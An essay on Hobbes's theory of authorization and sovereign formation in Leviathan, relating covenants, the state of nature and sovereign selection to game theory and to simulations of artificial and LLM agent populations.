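# Hobbes's authorization of a sovereign in multi-agent systems: can one dominant agent emerge from pairwise concessions?

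## Hobbes's problem and its translation into populations of artificial agents

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people without a government live in a state of war, and that they escape it by submitting to a single ruler, the sovereign. Researchers have since simulated populations of artificial agents that rob, threaten and yield to one another in pairwise encounters. Sometimes one agent becomes dominant, meaning that all the others yield to it. In other cases, several powers coexist or the leaders keep changing. The question is whether, and under what rules, pairwise concessions can produce a dominant agent.

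A deal between two agents binds only those two, so it isn't obvious that pairwise concessions can produce a single ruler. If Ben yields to Ann, Carl still has no obligation to her. If Dora then yields to Carl, the population has two rulers, and neither deal settles whether Ann or Carl should yield to the other. Ten agents make 45 pairs, and 45 separate deals could produce one ruler, four rulers, or a circle in which Ann commands Ben, Ben commands Carl, and Carl commands Ann. Hobbes requires one ruler over everybody, and he requires the subjects to authorize that ruler. This means taking the ruler's actions as their own, which subjects may be far from doing if they merely fear the ruler.

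### Life without a common power

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes describes the state of nature, the condition of people with no common power over them. He assumes that people are roughly equal, because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. Since nobody is strong enough to be safe, everyone has about the same hope of getting what they want, and two people who want a thing that only one can have become enemies. A simulation that allows only one-on-one fights rules out joining forces, so it starts from less equality than Hobbes assumed.

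Hobbes finds three causes of quarrel in human nature. People attack for gain out of competition, for safety out of diffidence (his word for distrust), and for reputation out of glory, even over "a word, a smile, a different opinion". Much of the argument depends on diffidence. Someone who would be content with a modest holding can't rely on defence alone while others may be gathering strength, so the reasonable course is to strike first and master as many people as possible, until there is "no other power great enough to endanger him". This already describes one agent growing by subduing others, although Hobbes presents it in this chapter as a cause of the war.

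Hobbes defines war as the whole period in which people know that others are disposed to fight and have no assurance to the contrary, even if no one is fighting. He compares it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. A researcher who measures war in a simulation by counting robberies may therefore record a quiet week in a population that Hobbes would still call at war, because every agent still expects an attack.

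Hobbes thinks kings are in a state of nature with each other, since they keep forts and guns on their frontiers and spy on their neighbours. He considers this less miserable than the state of nature between individuals because the kings' subjects can go on working. By that standard, if a population of agents settled into three secure camps, the camps would still be in a state of nature with each other, even though the agents within each camp had left it.

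### Why promises are unsafe

Chapter 14, *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, defines the right of nature as each person's liberty to use their own power, as they judge best, to preserve their own life. In a war of all against all, anything might help against an enemy, so this liberty covers everything, "even to one another's body". Hobbes argues that it is rational for people to lay down this unlimited right, but only if others do so too, because anyone who did so alone would become prey.

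A covenant is an agreement in which at least one party has to be trusted to perform later. For example, Ann agrees to hand over grain today and Ben agrees to guard her store next month. In the state of nature Ann has no assurance that Ben will turn up, and Hobbes writes that whoever performs first "does but betray himself to his enemy". A covenant that rests on trust on both sides is therefore void there upon any reasonable suspicion. Hobbes adds that the suspicion must come from something new, such as a fresh sign that Ben won't perform, since a fear that didn't stop Ann from promising can't excuse her afterwards. If there is a power over them both that can compel performance, the fear is no longer reasonable and Ann must deliver.

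In chapter 17, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, Hobbes argues that people cannot protect themselves through alliances alone. A few extra fighters on the other side can tip the balance against a small group. Members of a large crowd who each follow their own judgment waste their strength opposing one another, and an alliance for a single war falls apart once the common enemy is gone. He wants a standing power because "covenants, without the sword, are but words". In his definition, a great multitude covenant with one another to make themselves the authors of one person's acts, and that person is the commonwealth. The sovereign is the man or assembly that represents this person.

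There are two routes to it:

- Commonwealth by institution: people agree with one another to have the same sovereign.
- Commonwealth by acquisition: people submit to someone who already has them in his power.

The route by agreement looks circular, because covenants are unsafe without a sovereign and people are supposed to create the sovereign by covenant. Eggers (2011), in *Hobbes and game theory revisited*, thinks this is not a problem for Hobbes. On Eggers's reading, Hobbes wanted to show that no rational person could wish to live without government, and he did not need to explain how people would leave a state of nature that fully existed; he conceded in any case that most societies began in conquest. This seems right as a defence of Hobbes's justification of government, but it does not help someone writing a simulation, because the program has to move its agents from war to rule one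 step at a time and may well fail.

### One set of payoffs, two games

John Rawls and David Gauthier read the state of nature as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual peace to mutual war. Michael Moehler reads it as an assurance game, in which each side prefers peace as long as the other keeps it, and attacks only when it doubts that the other will. In *Unravelling into war*, Schaefer and Sohn (2021) help show how close these readings are by separating what an agent gets from how much the agent values it. An agent with no taste for dominating others values an outcome at its own payoff minus α times the gap between the two agents' payoffs, so α measures how much the agent dislikes inequality in either direction. The table applies this formula to the first of two agents.

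| First agent / second agent | Material payoffs | Value to the first agent if α = 0 | Value to the first agent if α = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace / peace | 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Attack / peace | 3, 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Peace / attack | 0, 3 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Attack / attack | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

When α is zero, an agent prefers attacking a peaceful neighbour (worth 3) to living in peace with it (worth 2), and two such agents are in a prisoner's dilemma. The preference reverses once α exceeds 1/3, even though the goods at stake stay the same. At α = 1/2, attacking is worth 1.5 and peace is still worth 2, and two such agents are in an assurance game.

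The choice of reading changes how much a sovereign has to do. In a prisoner's dilemma, talking doesn't help, since each agent would attack even a neighbour it fully trusted. Only punishment or another change in the payoffs can keep the peace. In an assurance game, peace is already stable once everyone expects it, so the sovereign's job is to make that expectation believable. Talking alone might be enough. Schaefer and Sohn cite laboratory experiments on such games in which communication made the peaceful outcome overwhelmingly likely. A modeller who gives agents assurance-game payoffs and a chat channel has therefore removed much of the need for a sovereign before the simulation starts.

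Neither game fully fits Hobbes's argument, because the prisoner's dilemma leaves no room for fear and the assurance game doesn't guarantee war. Eggers argues that no single game describes the state of nature. Some of its conflicts are over vital goods that two people can neither divide nor share. These conflicts are zero-sum, so peaceful cooperation isn't a possible outcome, and Eggers thinks their existence makes distrust reasonable everywhere else.

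In Schaefer and Sohn's model, distrust leads to war because each agent's α is hidden from the others. If α is spread evenly across a population from 1/3 to 1 and agents meet at random, universal peace is possible. Now suppose the range extends slightly below 1/3, so that 3 percent of agents would attack no matter what they expected. With the payoffs above, an agent keeps the peace only if it expects at least a share 1/2 + 1/(6α) of the others to do so. Agents just above 1/3 need near certainty, which they no longer have, so they attack too. That raises the share of attackers to 6 percent, which is too many for the next group, and the share keeps rising through 10, 15, 23 and 45 percent until everybody attacks. The agents can reach this point just by reasoning about each other, without any of them meeting an attacker.

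But the collapse depends on who is in the population. If α ranges up to 2 instead of 1, again with 3 percent unconditional attackers, the same calculation stops with about 5 percent attacking, and the rest can remain at peace. Schaefer and Sohn accept that partial cooperation can survive under some distributions, and describe the condition for war, roughly, as a population that is "not too altruistic".

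### Building the population

An agent-based model is a computer program that simulates many interacting agents, each with its own situation and rules of behaviour, and records what happens to the population as a whole. The programmer writes rules for individuals and then looks for patterns that none of the rules specify. Researchers call the appearance of such patterns emergence. *From Agents to Outcomes* (Pepinsky 2005) reviews work of this kind on international politics, which also lacks a common power.

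In an early application to Hobbes, *War or peace?* (2006), Peter Vanderschraaf filled an anarchic population with moderates, who most want mutual cooperation, and dominators, who most want to exploit the cooperation of others. Payoffs varied from agent to agent. Agents did not know one another's preferences and could not assume that others were rational. They met repeatedly and adjusted their conduct based on experience. Some runs settled into peace and others into war, depending on their starting conditions. But a small percentage of dominators could be enough to cause a war of all against all, because moderates who met them learned to attack first, and other moderates then learned to do the same from those moderates. According to Schaefer and Sohn, over a wide range of settings there was no war without dominators unless moderates often attacked by accident.

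Schaefer and Sohn object that a simulation yields a statistical regularity, whereas Hobbes wanted a deduction in the manner of geometry. The objection is fair as a point about fidelity to Hobbes. Vanderschraaf replies that a deduction requires agents who share a great deal of knowledge about one another, which people in anarchy are unlikely to have. The model also cannot produce a sovereign, because its agents can only keep the peace or attack, not surrender, and its only end states are peace and war.

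More recent work uses LLM agents, which are programs that prompt a large language model with a description of the agent's situation, ask what the agent does next, and turn the reply into a move. In *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), Dai, Yang and colleagues gave such agents food and land and had them choose each day between farming, trading and fighting, with survival as their main motive. Because the modeller no longer writes the decision rule, the agents can behave in richer ways, but their actions are harder to explain.

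Whoever builds an artificial population has to decide things that Hobbes could leave to the reader's knowledge of people, including what the agents want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* makes the general point that the parties' choice is indeterminate until the theorist has specified what they believe and how they rank the outcomes. Agents that care only about food and survival can compete and distrust one another, but they have no reason to seek glory. If they also care about standing, as Schaefer and Sohn's agents do, it matters to an agent whether a split is even or lopsided, even when its own share is the same.

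Memory matters at least as much. An agent that forgets a robbery has no particular reason to distrust the robber, and it can't stay loyal to a superior it doesn't remember. Long memories complicate the problem, because the threat of later retaliation can support cooperation without a ruler when patient agents expect to keep meeting indefinitely. Schaefer and Sohn point out that the same threat can also support many other patterns, including war.

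How closely a model matches Hobbes's problem also depends on what its agents can do to one another. A victim loses little by yielding to a robber who can only take some grain, but yielding to one who can kill looks much more like Hobbes's bargain, in which people submit to save their lives. The weak have none of the power that Hobbes credited them with unless agents can gang up on a strong neighbour or warn a third party about him.

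How a simulation defines submission is the design decision that most directly affects whether a ruler emerges. In these simulations, an agent concedes by submitting to another after a threat or a robbery. The concession might be a single payment that leaves both agents as free as before, or a lasting duty to obey or pay tribute. Suppose that Ben has conceded to Ann, and Ann later concedes to Carl. Depending on the program, Ben may remain subordinate only to Ann, come under Carl's control along with her, or go free.

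## What authorization means in Leviathan

An agent can submit to another without authorizing it. Hobbes explains what authorization adds to submission in chapter 16 of *Leviathan*, before he introduces the sovereign, using the everyday examples of attorneys, deputies and guardians.

### Actors and authors

Hobbes defines a person as someone whose words and actions are considered either his own or as representing someone else's. The Latin *persona* meant a stage mask, and Hobbes keeps the link with the theatre. He calls someone who speaks for himself a natural person and someone who speaks for another an artificial person. One human being can therefore be several persons at once. Hobbes quotes Cicero, who claimed to bear three: his own, his adversary's and the judge's.

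Hobbes calls a representative the actor, and the one represented the author, if the one represented owns what the representative does. He compares authority, the right to do an action, to dominion, the right to possess a thing. Someone acts by authority when they have a commission or licence from the person whose right it is. So Ben can sell Ann's grain by authority only if Ann had a right to sell it and let Ben do so for her.

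Owning an action mostly means answering for it. If Ben covenants on Ann's behalf to deliver grain to Carl in spring, Ann has to deliver it as if she had made the covenant herself. Hobbes applies the same rule to wrongdoing. If an actor has already covenanted to obey the author, and the author commands something against the law of nature (the rules by which reason directs people towards peace), the author, not the actor, breaks that law.

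The author answers only for what falls within the commission. Suppose Ann tells Ben to sell up to ten sacks of grain. Ben sells Carl the ten sacks and, to close the deal, promises him Ann's field as well. Ann owes the grain but not the field, because she is not the author of that promise. Hobbes puts the risk on Carl, since anyone who covenants with an actor without knowing the actor's authority "doth it at his own peril". Carl could have asked for proof of the commission, and he would have been free to walk away if Ben produced none. If an actor has invented the authority, the covenant binds only the actor, "there being no author but himself".

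In *Leviathan*, a person or thing can be represented without authorizing its representative. An overseer can represent a bridge or a hospital, which can't authorize anyone, so the overseer's authority comes from whoever owns or governs it. Guardians can represent young children and the insane, who cannot be authors of a guardian's actions unless they later gain or recover their reason and judge those actions reasonable. Orwin (1975), in *On the Sovereign Authorization*, points out that Hobbes presents authorization as only one kind of representation but uses no other kind in his political doctrine.

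For Hobbes, a multitude becomes one person when one representative acts for it with the consent of every member. The unity lies in the representative, because the members remain many. Each member gives authority separately. If they give it "without stint", each owns everything the representative does, but if they limit it, nobody owns more than the commission covered. Authorization therefore does not itself require an unlimited ruler, and Hobbes needs a further argument to get one.

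### The two acts in the formula

In chapter 17, Hobbes imagines every person saying to every other, "I authorise and give up my right of governing myself to this man", on condition that the listener does the same. The speaker may name an assembly instead of a man. *Hobbes's Social Contract*, a set of course notes from Pomona College, calls the first act ("authorise") authorization and the second ("give up my right") alienation, and the two have quite different effects.

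Hobbes says in chapter 14 that giving up a right doesn't give anyone else a new one, because everyone already has a natural right to everything. Suppose Ann and Ben both draw water from a well, and Ann gives up her right in Ben's favour. Ben gains no new freedom, but Ann must now keep out of his way, though Carl need not. If Ben fouls the well, Ann isn't responsible, because the act is his.

Authorizing has nearly the opposite effect. If Ann authorizes Ben to sell water for her, his bargains bind her, but she can still draw and sell water herself and has no duty to obey him. Hobbes accepts this even for the sovereign, writing in chapter 21 that the words "I authorise, or take upon me, all his actions" put no restriction at all on the subject's natural liberty.

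If people only surrendered to a ruler, nobody would resist, but the ruler's acts would be only the ruler's own. Authorization makes everybody answerable for those acts, but without surrender it would produce a spokesman whom nobody has to obey.

The philosopher David Gauthier draws a slightly different distinction in the outline of a draft paper, *Hobbes on Sovereign Authority*. He lists two things a person can do with the right of nature: renounce it, or authorize, which the outline glosses as "giving (up) use of right". On this reading, the subject still has the right while the sovereign exercises it, roughly as a landlord still owns a house that a tenant occupies. The bracketed "up" matters because a subject who merely gives the use of a right might ask for it back, whereas one who has given up the use can't, even though the right is still theirs.

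### What follows for subjects and sovereign

Hobbes draws most of his political conclusions in chapter 18. *Authorization in the social contract* (2013), a seminar handout, lays out the arguments for four of them step by step. Each argument combines the premise that subjects authorize the sovereign's actions with one other premise.

| Added premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Nobody can do an injustice to himself. | The sovereign cannot treat subjects unjustly. |
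| Nobody can accuse himself of breaking a covenant. | Subjects cannot accuse the sovereign of breaking one. |
| Nobody can justly punish another for what he himself did. | Subjects cannot justly punish the sovereign. |
| It is unjust to do what one's own authority may punish. | A subject who tries to depose the sovereign acts unjustly. |

So a subject who complains of injury from the sovereign complains of something "whereof he himself is author". Hobbes applies this to lawsuits. He allows a subject to sue the sovereign over a debt or a piece of land where an existing law settles the matter, because the sovereign is then claiming only what the law gives. If the sovereign takes the land by virtue of sovereign power, the subject cannot sue, because he would be suing himself.

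Hobbes says that sovereigns may commit iniquity, but not injustice "in the proper signification". His example is King David, who had Uriah, an innocent subject, killed. David sinned against God and against equity, but he did no injury to Uriah, because Uriah had given him the right to do what he pleased. This harsh conclusion depends entirely on Uriah having authorized David without limit. If Uriah's authorization had excluded killing the innocent, he would have had a complaint under the rules of chapter 16.

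Hobbes argues that the subjects can't set such a limit because the sovereign makes no covenant with them. They covenant only with one another, and that covenant gives the sovereign the right to act for them. A ruler could not covenant with all the subjects as a single party beforehand, because they are not yet one person. He could covenant with each of them separately, but Hobbes thinks this would be useless, because any act a subject later called a breach would be that subject's own act, and everyone else's too.

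This last step assumes what it needs to prove. If each subject had covenanted for a limited ruler, an act beyond the limit would not be the subject's own, just as the promise of the field wasn't Ann's. Hobbes has a better argument in the same paragraph. If one subject says that the sovereign has broken the terms and another denies it, nobody has the authority to settle the dispute, and it "returns therefore to the sword". This practical argument against limits applies to any ruler whose conditions have no independent judge. It also explains why chapter 17 limits the sovereign so little when it says that subjects own what he does "in those things which concern the common peace and safety", since the sovereign judges which things those are.

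### What the earlier books lacked

Neither of the two earlier versions of Hobbes's political theory contains authorization. In *The Elements of Law*, circulated in 1640, the members of a commonwealth transfer their strength to the sovereign. Since nobody can hand over strength, Hobbes explains that this only means giving up the right to resist. He keeps this explanation in *De Cive*, published in 1642, where each citizen promises every other not to resist the ruler's will or refuse the ruler the use of their wealth and strength against others. The formula is that I convey my right to this party if you convey yours. Skinner notes in *Hobbes on Persons, Authors and Representatives* (2007) that neither book has anything corresponding to chapter 16 of *Leviathan*.

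The older version doesn't explain what makes the ruler's acts the acts of the citizens. Chapter 14 of *Leviathan* makes this gap easy to see. If giving up a right only removes an obstacle, then a ruler to whom everyone has surrendered is still in the state of nature, with the same right as before and fewer people in the way. *De Cive* does call the city one person whose will stands for the will of all, so Hobbes had already reached the conclusion, but he had not yet developed the account of authors and actors that supports it.

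*De Cive* also gives a weaker argument for the ruler's immunity than *Leviathan* does. Hobbes argues there that nobody may punish the ruler because citizens who have submitted no longer have enough strength, or enough right, to do so. This explains less clearly why a citizen shouldn't feel wronged by the ruler's acts. In *Leviathan* the citizen is the author of those acts, so Hobbes can rule out that complaint too.

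Historians disagree about whether Hobbes added authorization to repair his theory or to fight a political opponent. *The puzzle of the sovereign's smile* (Odzuck, 2024) surveys the positions. Hanna Pitkin, among others, thinks he was fixing a philosophical weakness. Skinner argues that parliamentarian writers of the 1640s had already used the language of authorization against the king, and that Hobbes adopted it to show that their premises didn't support their radical conclusions. The two motives are compatible, and Michael Green and Kinch Hoekstra each allow for both. Scholars have also asked whether authorization made the earlier surrender of rights redundant. A. P. Martinich thinks it did, and that Hobbes should have dropped the surrender.

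### Authorizing one's own punishment

Hobbes's idea of authorization is hard to apply when the sovereign punishes a subject who authorized him. In chapter 18, Hobbes writes that a rebel whom the sovereign kills is "author of his own punishment". Yet in chapter 28, *Of Punishments and Rewards*, he says that the subjects never gave the sovereign the right to punish. A covenant not to resist violence is void, so a subject can't have given anybody a right to lay violent hands on him. The sovereign already had the right that everyone has in the state of nature, to hurt or kill for the sake of safety. When the subjects laid down their right, only the sovereign kept his, and he was better able to use it.

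The two chapters are easier to reconcile if one separates the source of a right from responsibility for its use. The sovereign's liberty to hurt Ben is older than the commonwealth, but Ben's authorship makes the hurt a public act rather than a private attack. Hobbes relies on this later in chapter 28, where he says harm from a usurper is hostility and not punishment, because the person condemned is not the author of the usurper's acts.

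However, Chapter 16 defines authority as a right that comes from the author, and Hobbes's law of nature forbids people to destroy their own lives. Ben therefore has no right to hang himself that he could give to the sovereign. His authorship must make him responsible for his own hanging without supplying the right to carry it out, whereas Ann's authorship does give her agent the right to sell her grain.

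Green's notes for a seminar on punishment, *Hobbes on authorization* (2014), distinguish liberties from claims. A person has a liberty to do something if no obligation forbids it, and a claim if somebody else owes them an obligation. The sovereign has a liberty to hang Ben but no claim that Ben hold still, and Ben has a liberty to fight the hangman. The sovereign does have a claim that Carl not defend Ben, because Carl has given up the right to defend other people. In *De Cive*, punishment rests entirely on this promise, as each citizen contracts not to help whoever is to be punished. Hobbes observes there that people keep such contracts well enough until they or their close friends face punishment.

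### Resisting death and losing protection

In chapter 21, Hobbes says that a subject, even one justly condemned, may refuse to kill or wound himself, refuse to go without food or medicine, resist those who come to kill him, and decline to confess to a crime without assurance of pardon. He reasons that permitting an act differs from promising to perform it. He finds "Kill me, or my fellow, if you please" in the subject's words of submission, but not "I will kill myself, or my fellow".

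A subject's duty to carry out dangerous orders comes from the purpose of the commonwealth, so the subject must obey if refusing would defeat that purpose. A conscript may therefore send a capable substitute, and Hobbes also makes allowance for "natural timorousness". But a volunteer who has taken the pay may not run, and nobody may refuse when the defence of the country needs everyone who can fight. Much of this was already in *De Cive*, where a son whom the ruler orders to execute his father may refuse, because somebody else will do it and the refusal does not diminish the ruler's right.

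Hobbes asks whether many people who have rebelled unjustly, and who each now expect to be put to death, have the liberty to join together and defend one another. He replies, "Certainly they have." Defending their lives adds no new injustice to the rebellion, but once they are offered a pardon, they can no longer plead self-defence. Bishop Bramhall, a contemporary, suggested renaming the book the "Rebells catechism".

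Robert Filmer, another contemporary, saw a plain contradiction in Hobbes's claim that submission leaves natural liberty unrestricted, since the subject in chapter 17 gives up the right of self-government. The difference between authorizing and giving up a right partly resolves this, because only giving up a right restricts liberty. But Hobbes writes in chapter 21 that the subject's consent "is contained in" the words of authorization, as if the subject no longer gave up a right. Martinich concludes that the two chapters contain two theories, and that the later one is better.

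For Hobbes, subjects' obligation to the sovereign lasts "as long, and no longer" than the sovereign's power to protect them, because no covenant can remove people's right to protect themselves when nobody else can. A banished subject is not a subject while the banishment lasts. If a monarch gives up the throne for himself and his heirs, everyone returns to the liberty of nature. If an enemy holds the monarch prisoner, the monarch keeps the right to rule, and the subjects must obey the magistrates already in office. Hobbes also lets a captured subject submit to the captor in exchange for life and bodily liberty.

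### Whether the sovereign is an agent the subjects can dismiss

These exceptions have led some readers to doubt that Hobbes's subjects surrender anything permanently, and others to doubt that his sovereign represents them at all. Pitkin raised the second doubt in *Hobbes's Concept of Representation* (1964). We normally expect representatives to look after the interests of the people they represent and to answer to them in some way. Hobbes's sovereign can ignore his subjects' wishes and still count as representing them, because Hobbes's only test is who gave the authority at the start. Pitkin concludes that Hobbes described a formal part of representation and left out much of its substance.

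I think a modern lawyer would object to the sovereign's unlimited commission rather than to the definition of authorization in chapter 16, because an attorney with written instructions satisfies that definition as well as a king does.

Skinner argues that the sovereign represents the state rather than the individual subjects. The state is a purely artificial person, distinct from both the ruler and the crowd. When the subjects authorize the ruler, the ruler's acts count as acts of the state, much as an overseer's acts count as those of a bridge. This explains how debts and treaties can outlive the king who made them. But Hobbes says that nobody can represent a bridge until there is a civil government, so the comparison can't explain how the first government acquired its own artificial person.

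Jean Hampton's *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986) makes the most damaging argument for Hobbes's absolutism. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can give up the right to defend their own life.
2. Each subject must therefore judge when their life is in danger, and what will best preserve it.
3. A subject who reasons this way will obey only while obedience looks safer than disobedience.
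4. The sovereign's power consists of the subjects' obedience.
5. So the sovereign rules only for as long as enough subjects judge the arrangement to be good for them.

A ruler in that position looks like an agent whom the subjects have hired and can dismiss, not a master to whom they have surrendered for good. Hampton finds "no successful geometric deduction of absolute sovereignty" in Leviathan, and thinks Hobbes's premises support the hiring model instead.

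Sheridan, in *Resisting the Scaffold* (2011), disputes the second step, arguing that self-preservation justifies resistance only in narrowly defined circumstances. Ben may judge that the man with the axe is about to kill him, but it doesn't follow that he may judge whether the sovereign is keeping the country safe. Hobbes denies that individuals are fit to judge what the sovereign legislates.

The inference from a right to resist the sovereign to a right to dismiss him is also open to question. An employer who sacks an agent ends the agent's authority in everyone's dealings with the firm. A condemned man who fights his guards doesn't end the sovereign's authority, because he remains the author of the sentence, his neighbours must still stay out of the fight, and the sovereign's other commands remain in force. Susanne Sreedhar similarly holds that subjects authorize everything the sovereign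 does, but that their obligation to obey is conditional. In *De Cive*, citizens also have obligations both to each other and to the ruler, so even a unanimous people could not rightfully remove the ruler without his consent.

Odzuck argues differently, from the rule in chapter 14 that if someone's words seem to give up the safety they were meant to secure, we should assume the speaker misunderstood them. On this reading, a subject who says "all his actions" has authorized only those compatible with self-preservation. This seems to me the less convincing half of Odzuck's solution, because Hobbes speaks in chapter 21 of "allowing him to kill me", and Uriah's case requires an authorization that covers his death.

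The other half of the argument is stronger. Odzuck, following Peter Steinberger, argues that a sovereign's authority can be unlimited while the sovereign exists, even though that existence depends on conditions. On this view, a sovereign who fails to protect the subjects stops being sovereign, so they have no sovereign to dismiss.

This saves the logic of absolute authority but leaves much of Hampton's argument intact. Someone has to decide whether protection has failed, and Hobbes leaves only the sovereign and the frightened individual to judge. Andrew Cohen's dissertation, *Hobbesian Political Authority and the Right of Resistance* (1994), raises the same difficulty, that any retained right leaves room for private judgment, which authority is supposed to exclude. If enough people conclude at once that they are no longer safe, the sovereign loses the power to protect them, and their conclusion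 becomes true. So Hampton seems right about how a sovereign's power could collapse, and the critics seem right that Hobbes gives no subject the power to revoke it at will.

### A checklist for authorization

Obedience, tribute and fear don't appear in the following list. They may accompany authorization, but an agent can display all three towards a dominant agent whose acts it doesn't own. For a sovereign, Hobbes also needs everybody to authorize the same actor and to give up the right of self-government. A relation between two agents counts as authorization, in the sense of chapter 16, if it contains these things:

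- An author able to own an action, which for Hobbes means a being with the use of reason. Taken strictly, this excludes a simple simulated agent from the start, and a researcher can ask only whether its rules reproduce the rest of the relation.
- A right to act that the author already has. Punishment is the awkward exception.
- A sign that the author is willing. Words are the clearest sign. Silence or holding back can serve, but only if it is good evidence of what the author wills.
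- An actor who acts in the author's name. Ben selling his own grain doesn't represent Ann, however much she fears him.
- A commission with some scope, whether limited or "without stint", so that there is an answer to the question of which acts it covers.
- Consequences for the author. The actor's covenants bind the author as far as the commission reaches, and the author can't treat an act within it as an injury by somebody else.

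## How agreements between pairs can name one sovereign

In Hobbes's commonwealth by institution, each pair of people agrees on a third person to rule them both. These separate agreements can produce a single ruler, provided all the pairs choose the same person and everyone keeps their word afterwards.

### The covenant of each with each

Hobbes writes in chapter 17 of *Leviathan* that a commonwealth arises from a covenant "of every man with every man". For example, Ben tells Dora that he authorizes Ann and gives up to her his right to govern himself, on condition that Dora does the same, while Ann promises nothing. *The Sovereign*, an annotated version of the chapter, notes that Hobbes uses "thou" and "thy" here, which he rarely does in the book, to emphasize that the covenant is one-on-one.

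Pomona College's *Two social contracts* calls this contract "horizontal", because the subjects make it with each other. In a commonwealth by acquisition, the contract is "vertical", because the subjects make it with the sovereign. The concessions in the simulations are also vertical. When Ben yields to Ann after a robbery, Dora is not part of the deal and promises nothing about Ann.

Nine people form 36 pairs. If all 36 pairs agree on Ann, she rules all nine. If five people will accept only Ann and four will accept only Carl, the five complete 10 agreements among themselves and the four complete 6, but the 20 agreements between the two groups fail. Ann and Carl each have a following, and the two groups are still in a state of nature with each other. If only one person holds out against Ann, 28 agreements succeed and she rules the other eight. Hobbes says only that it is "as if" everyone spoke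 to everyone. He doesn't expect people to hold all these conversations, which would number 499,500 among a thousand subjects.

The horizontal form also makes the arrangement harder to undo. Hobbes argues that if eight of Ann's nine subjects depose her, they break the covenant each made with the ninth and take from Ann what they have already given her. In a purely vertical arrangement, Ben could desert Ann without breaking any promise to Dora.

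### Agreeing on the name

Hobbes doesn't explain how all the pairs come to name the same sovereign. Mikelman (2014), in *Electing the Leviathan*, calls this the "monarch-selection problem". Jean Hampton treats it as a battle of the sexes, a game in which a couple want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go. Zenzinger's *Critical Notice*, a review of Hampton's book, explains that each person would most like to be sovereign, because the sovereign is safest, but would rather obey someone else than have no single sovereign.

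Here is a version with three agents. Each names a ruler, and there is a ruler only if all three name the same one.

| Outcome | Ann's payoff | Ben's payoff | Carl's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| All name Ann | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| All name Ben | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| All name Carl | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once everyone has named Ann, no agent gains by being the only one to switch. Carl would prefer Ben, but if he alone named Ben, his payoff would fall from 2 to 0. The same is true if all three name Ben or all three name Carl. The stalemate in which each agent names itself is also stable, because no single change can produce agreement. If the three picked names at random, they would agree one time in nine.

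Suppose instead that two votes out of three are enough. Any one agent can now end the stalemate, but who rules depends on who gives way first. If Ann does, she votes for Carl, her second choice, and he rules. If Ben does, Ann rules, and if Carl does, Ben rules. Ann gets 3 by giving way. By waiting, she gets 4 if Ben gives way first, 2 if Carl does, and 0 if neither does.

One way out, Hampton suggests, is for Ann to offer Ben a side payment, such as a promise to yield to him next time. The two could also negotiate. Since negotiation may take a lot of time and effort, Hampton also proposes a series of ballots. Everyone presumably votes for themselves in the first round. In later rounds, people switch their votes to an acceptable ruler with a reasonable chance of winning, until one candidate has a majority.

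Zenzinger objects that these methods require foresight, while Hampton attributes the war to a lack of it. In Hampton's account, many people miss the long-term benefits of cooperation, and prudent people attack because they can't tell whom to trust. But someone who can't see past the present encounter won't value a future favour or change a vote for the sake of a later round, so only prudent people could choose a sovereign in these ways.

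Zenzinger then asks how many prudent people a population could contain and still be at war. In the example, a prudent agent gets 3 from mutual cooperation and 1 from mutual conflict, and assumes that others will decide as she does. If c is the share of prudent agents and r is the chance that another agent recognizes her as prudent, then on Zenzinger's formula she cooperates when 3cr is greater than (1 − c) + (1 − r). With r at 0.5, she cooperates once more than 60 percent of people are prudent, and with r at 0.7, once more than 42 percent are.

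The formula double-counts people who are both short-sighted and mistaken about her. Correcting this lowers the thresholds to 50 and 36 percent, which makes the objection stronger. If people recognize prudence at least half the time, war occurs only when the prudent are at most half the population. The prudent would then have to impose their sovereign on everyone else, and most subjects would live under a conqueror.

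Mikelman objects that Hampton doesn't say what makes a candidate acceptable as a ruler. If voters want gifts and reflected glory, they will back friends and relatives, then gradually switch to strangers who look likely to win, so the winner will be someone with many friends. On Russell Hardin's reading of Hobbes, it hardly matters who becomes sovereign as long as people agree on someone. In that case, a lottery would produce an equally good ruler with much less effort.

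Mikelman defends the ballots by arguing that Hobbes thought a ruler's ability mattered. Hobbes warns, for instance, that sovereigns weaken the state when they punish the innocent or fail to teach people why they should obey. Voters who have fought, traded with or served under a candidate know something about the candidate's ability, and a lottery makes no use of what they know. But this advantage seems small in a large population. Mikelman accepts that no candidate is likely to have met more than half the voters, so many people vote for whoever is already ahead.

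The agents also have to agree on how to choose a sovereign. Vanderschraaf (1999), in *Instituting the Hobbesian Commonwealth*, argues that they apparently could agree only if they picked one at random. In the example above, a fair lottery favours nobody and is worth 3 to each agent on average. But an agent who expects to win a ballot or a fight has a reason to refuse the lottery, so random choice works best among agents who can't predict who would win by other means.

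### The majority and those who lose the vote

In chapter 18, *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, Hobbes has the members of the multitude covenant with one another, before anyone has won, to authorize whichever man or assembly "the major part" chooses. Each pair therefore agrees on a procedure, and among nine people all 36 agreements have the same content even if each person has a different favourite. The procedure also lets the nine choose one of themselves. If Ann covenants with the other eight to accept the winner and then wins, she owes them nothing under that promise.

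Voting may still fail to produce a ruler. If "the major part" means more than half, a vote that splits 4, 3 and 2 elects nobody. In *De Cive*, Hobbes has the people vote on one specific man, distinguished from the rest by "his name or some other mark". That would prevent a split, but Mikelman thinks it only restates the problem, because almost any property could serve as the mark.

A majority vote also leaves a minority who voted against the winner. If Ann beats Carl by five votes to four, Hobbes argues that Carl's supporters must accept her because they joined the assembly voluntarily, and so tacitly covenanted to abide by its decision. This argument works reasonably well for people who knew the rules and could have stayed away, but it doesn't cover someone who never joined.

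Hobbes has a harsher argument about that person. Whether or not anyone asked for his consent, he must submit or "be left in the condition of war he was in before", where anybody may destroy him without injustice. This shows at most that the majority does him no wrong by attacking him, not that he owes Ann obedience. He still has his natural right to fight back. If he gives in, he submits under threat, like a subject in a commonwealth by acquisition.

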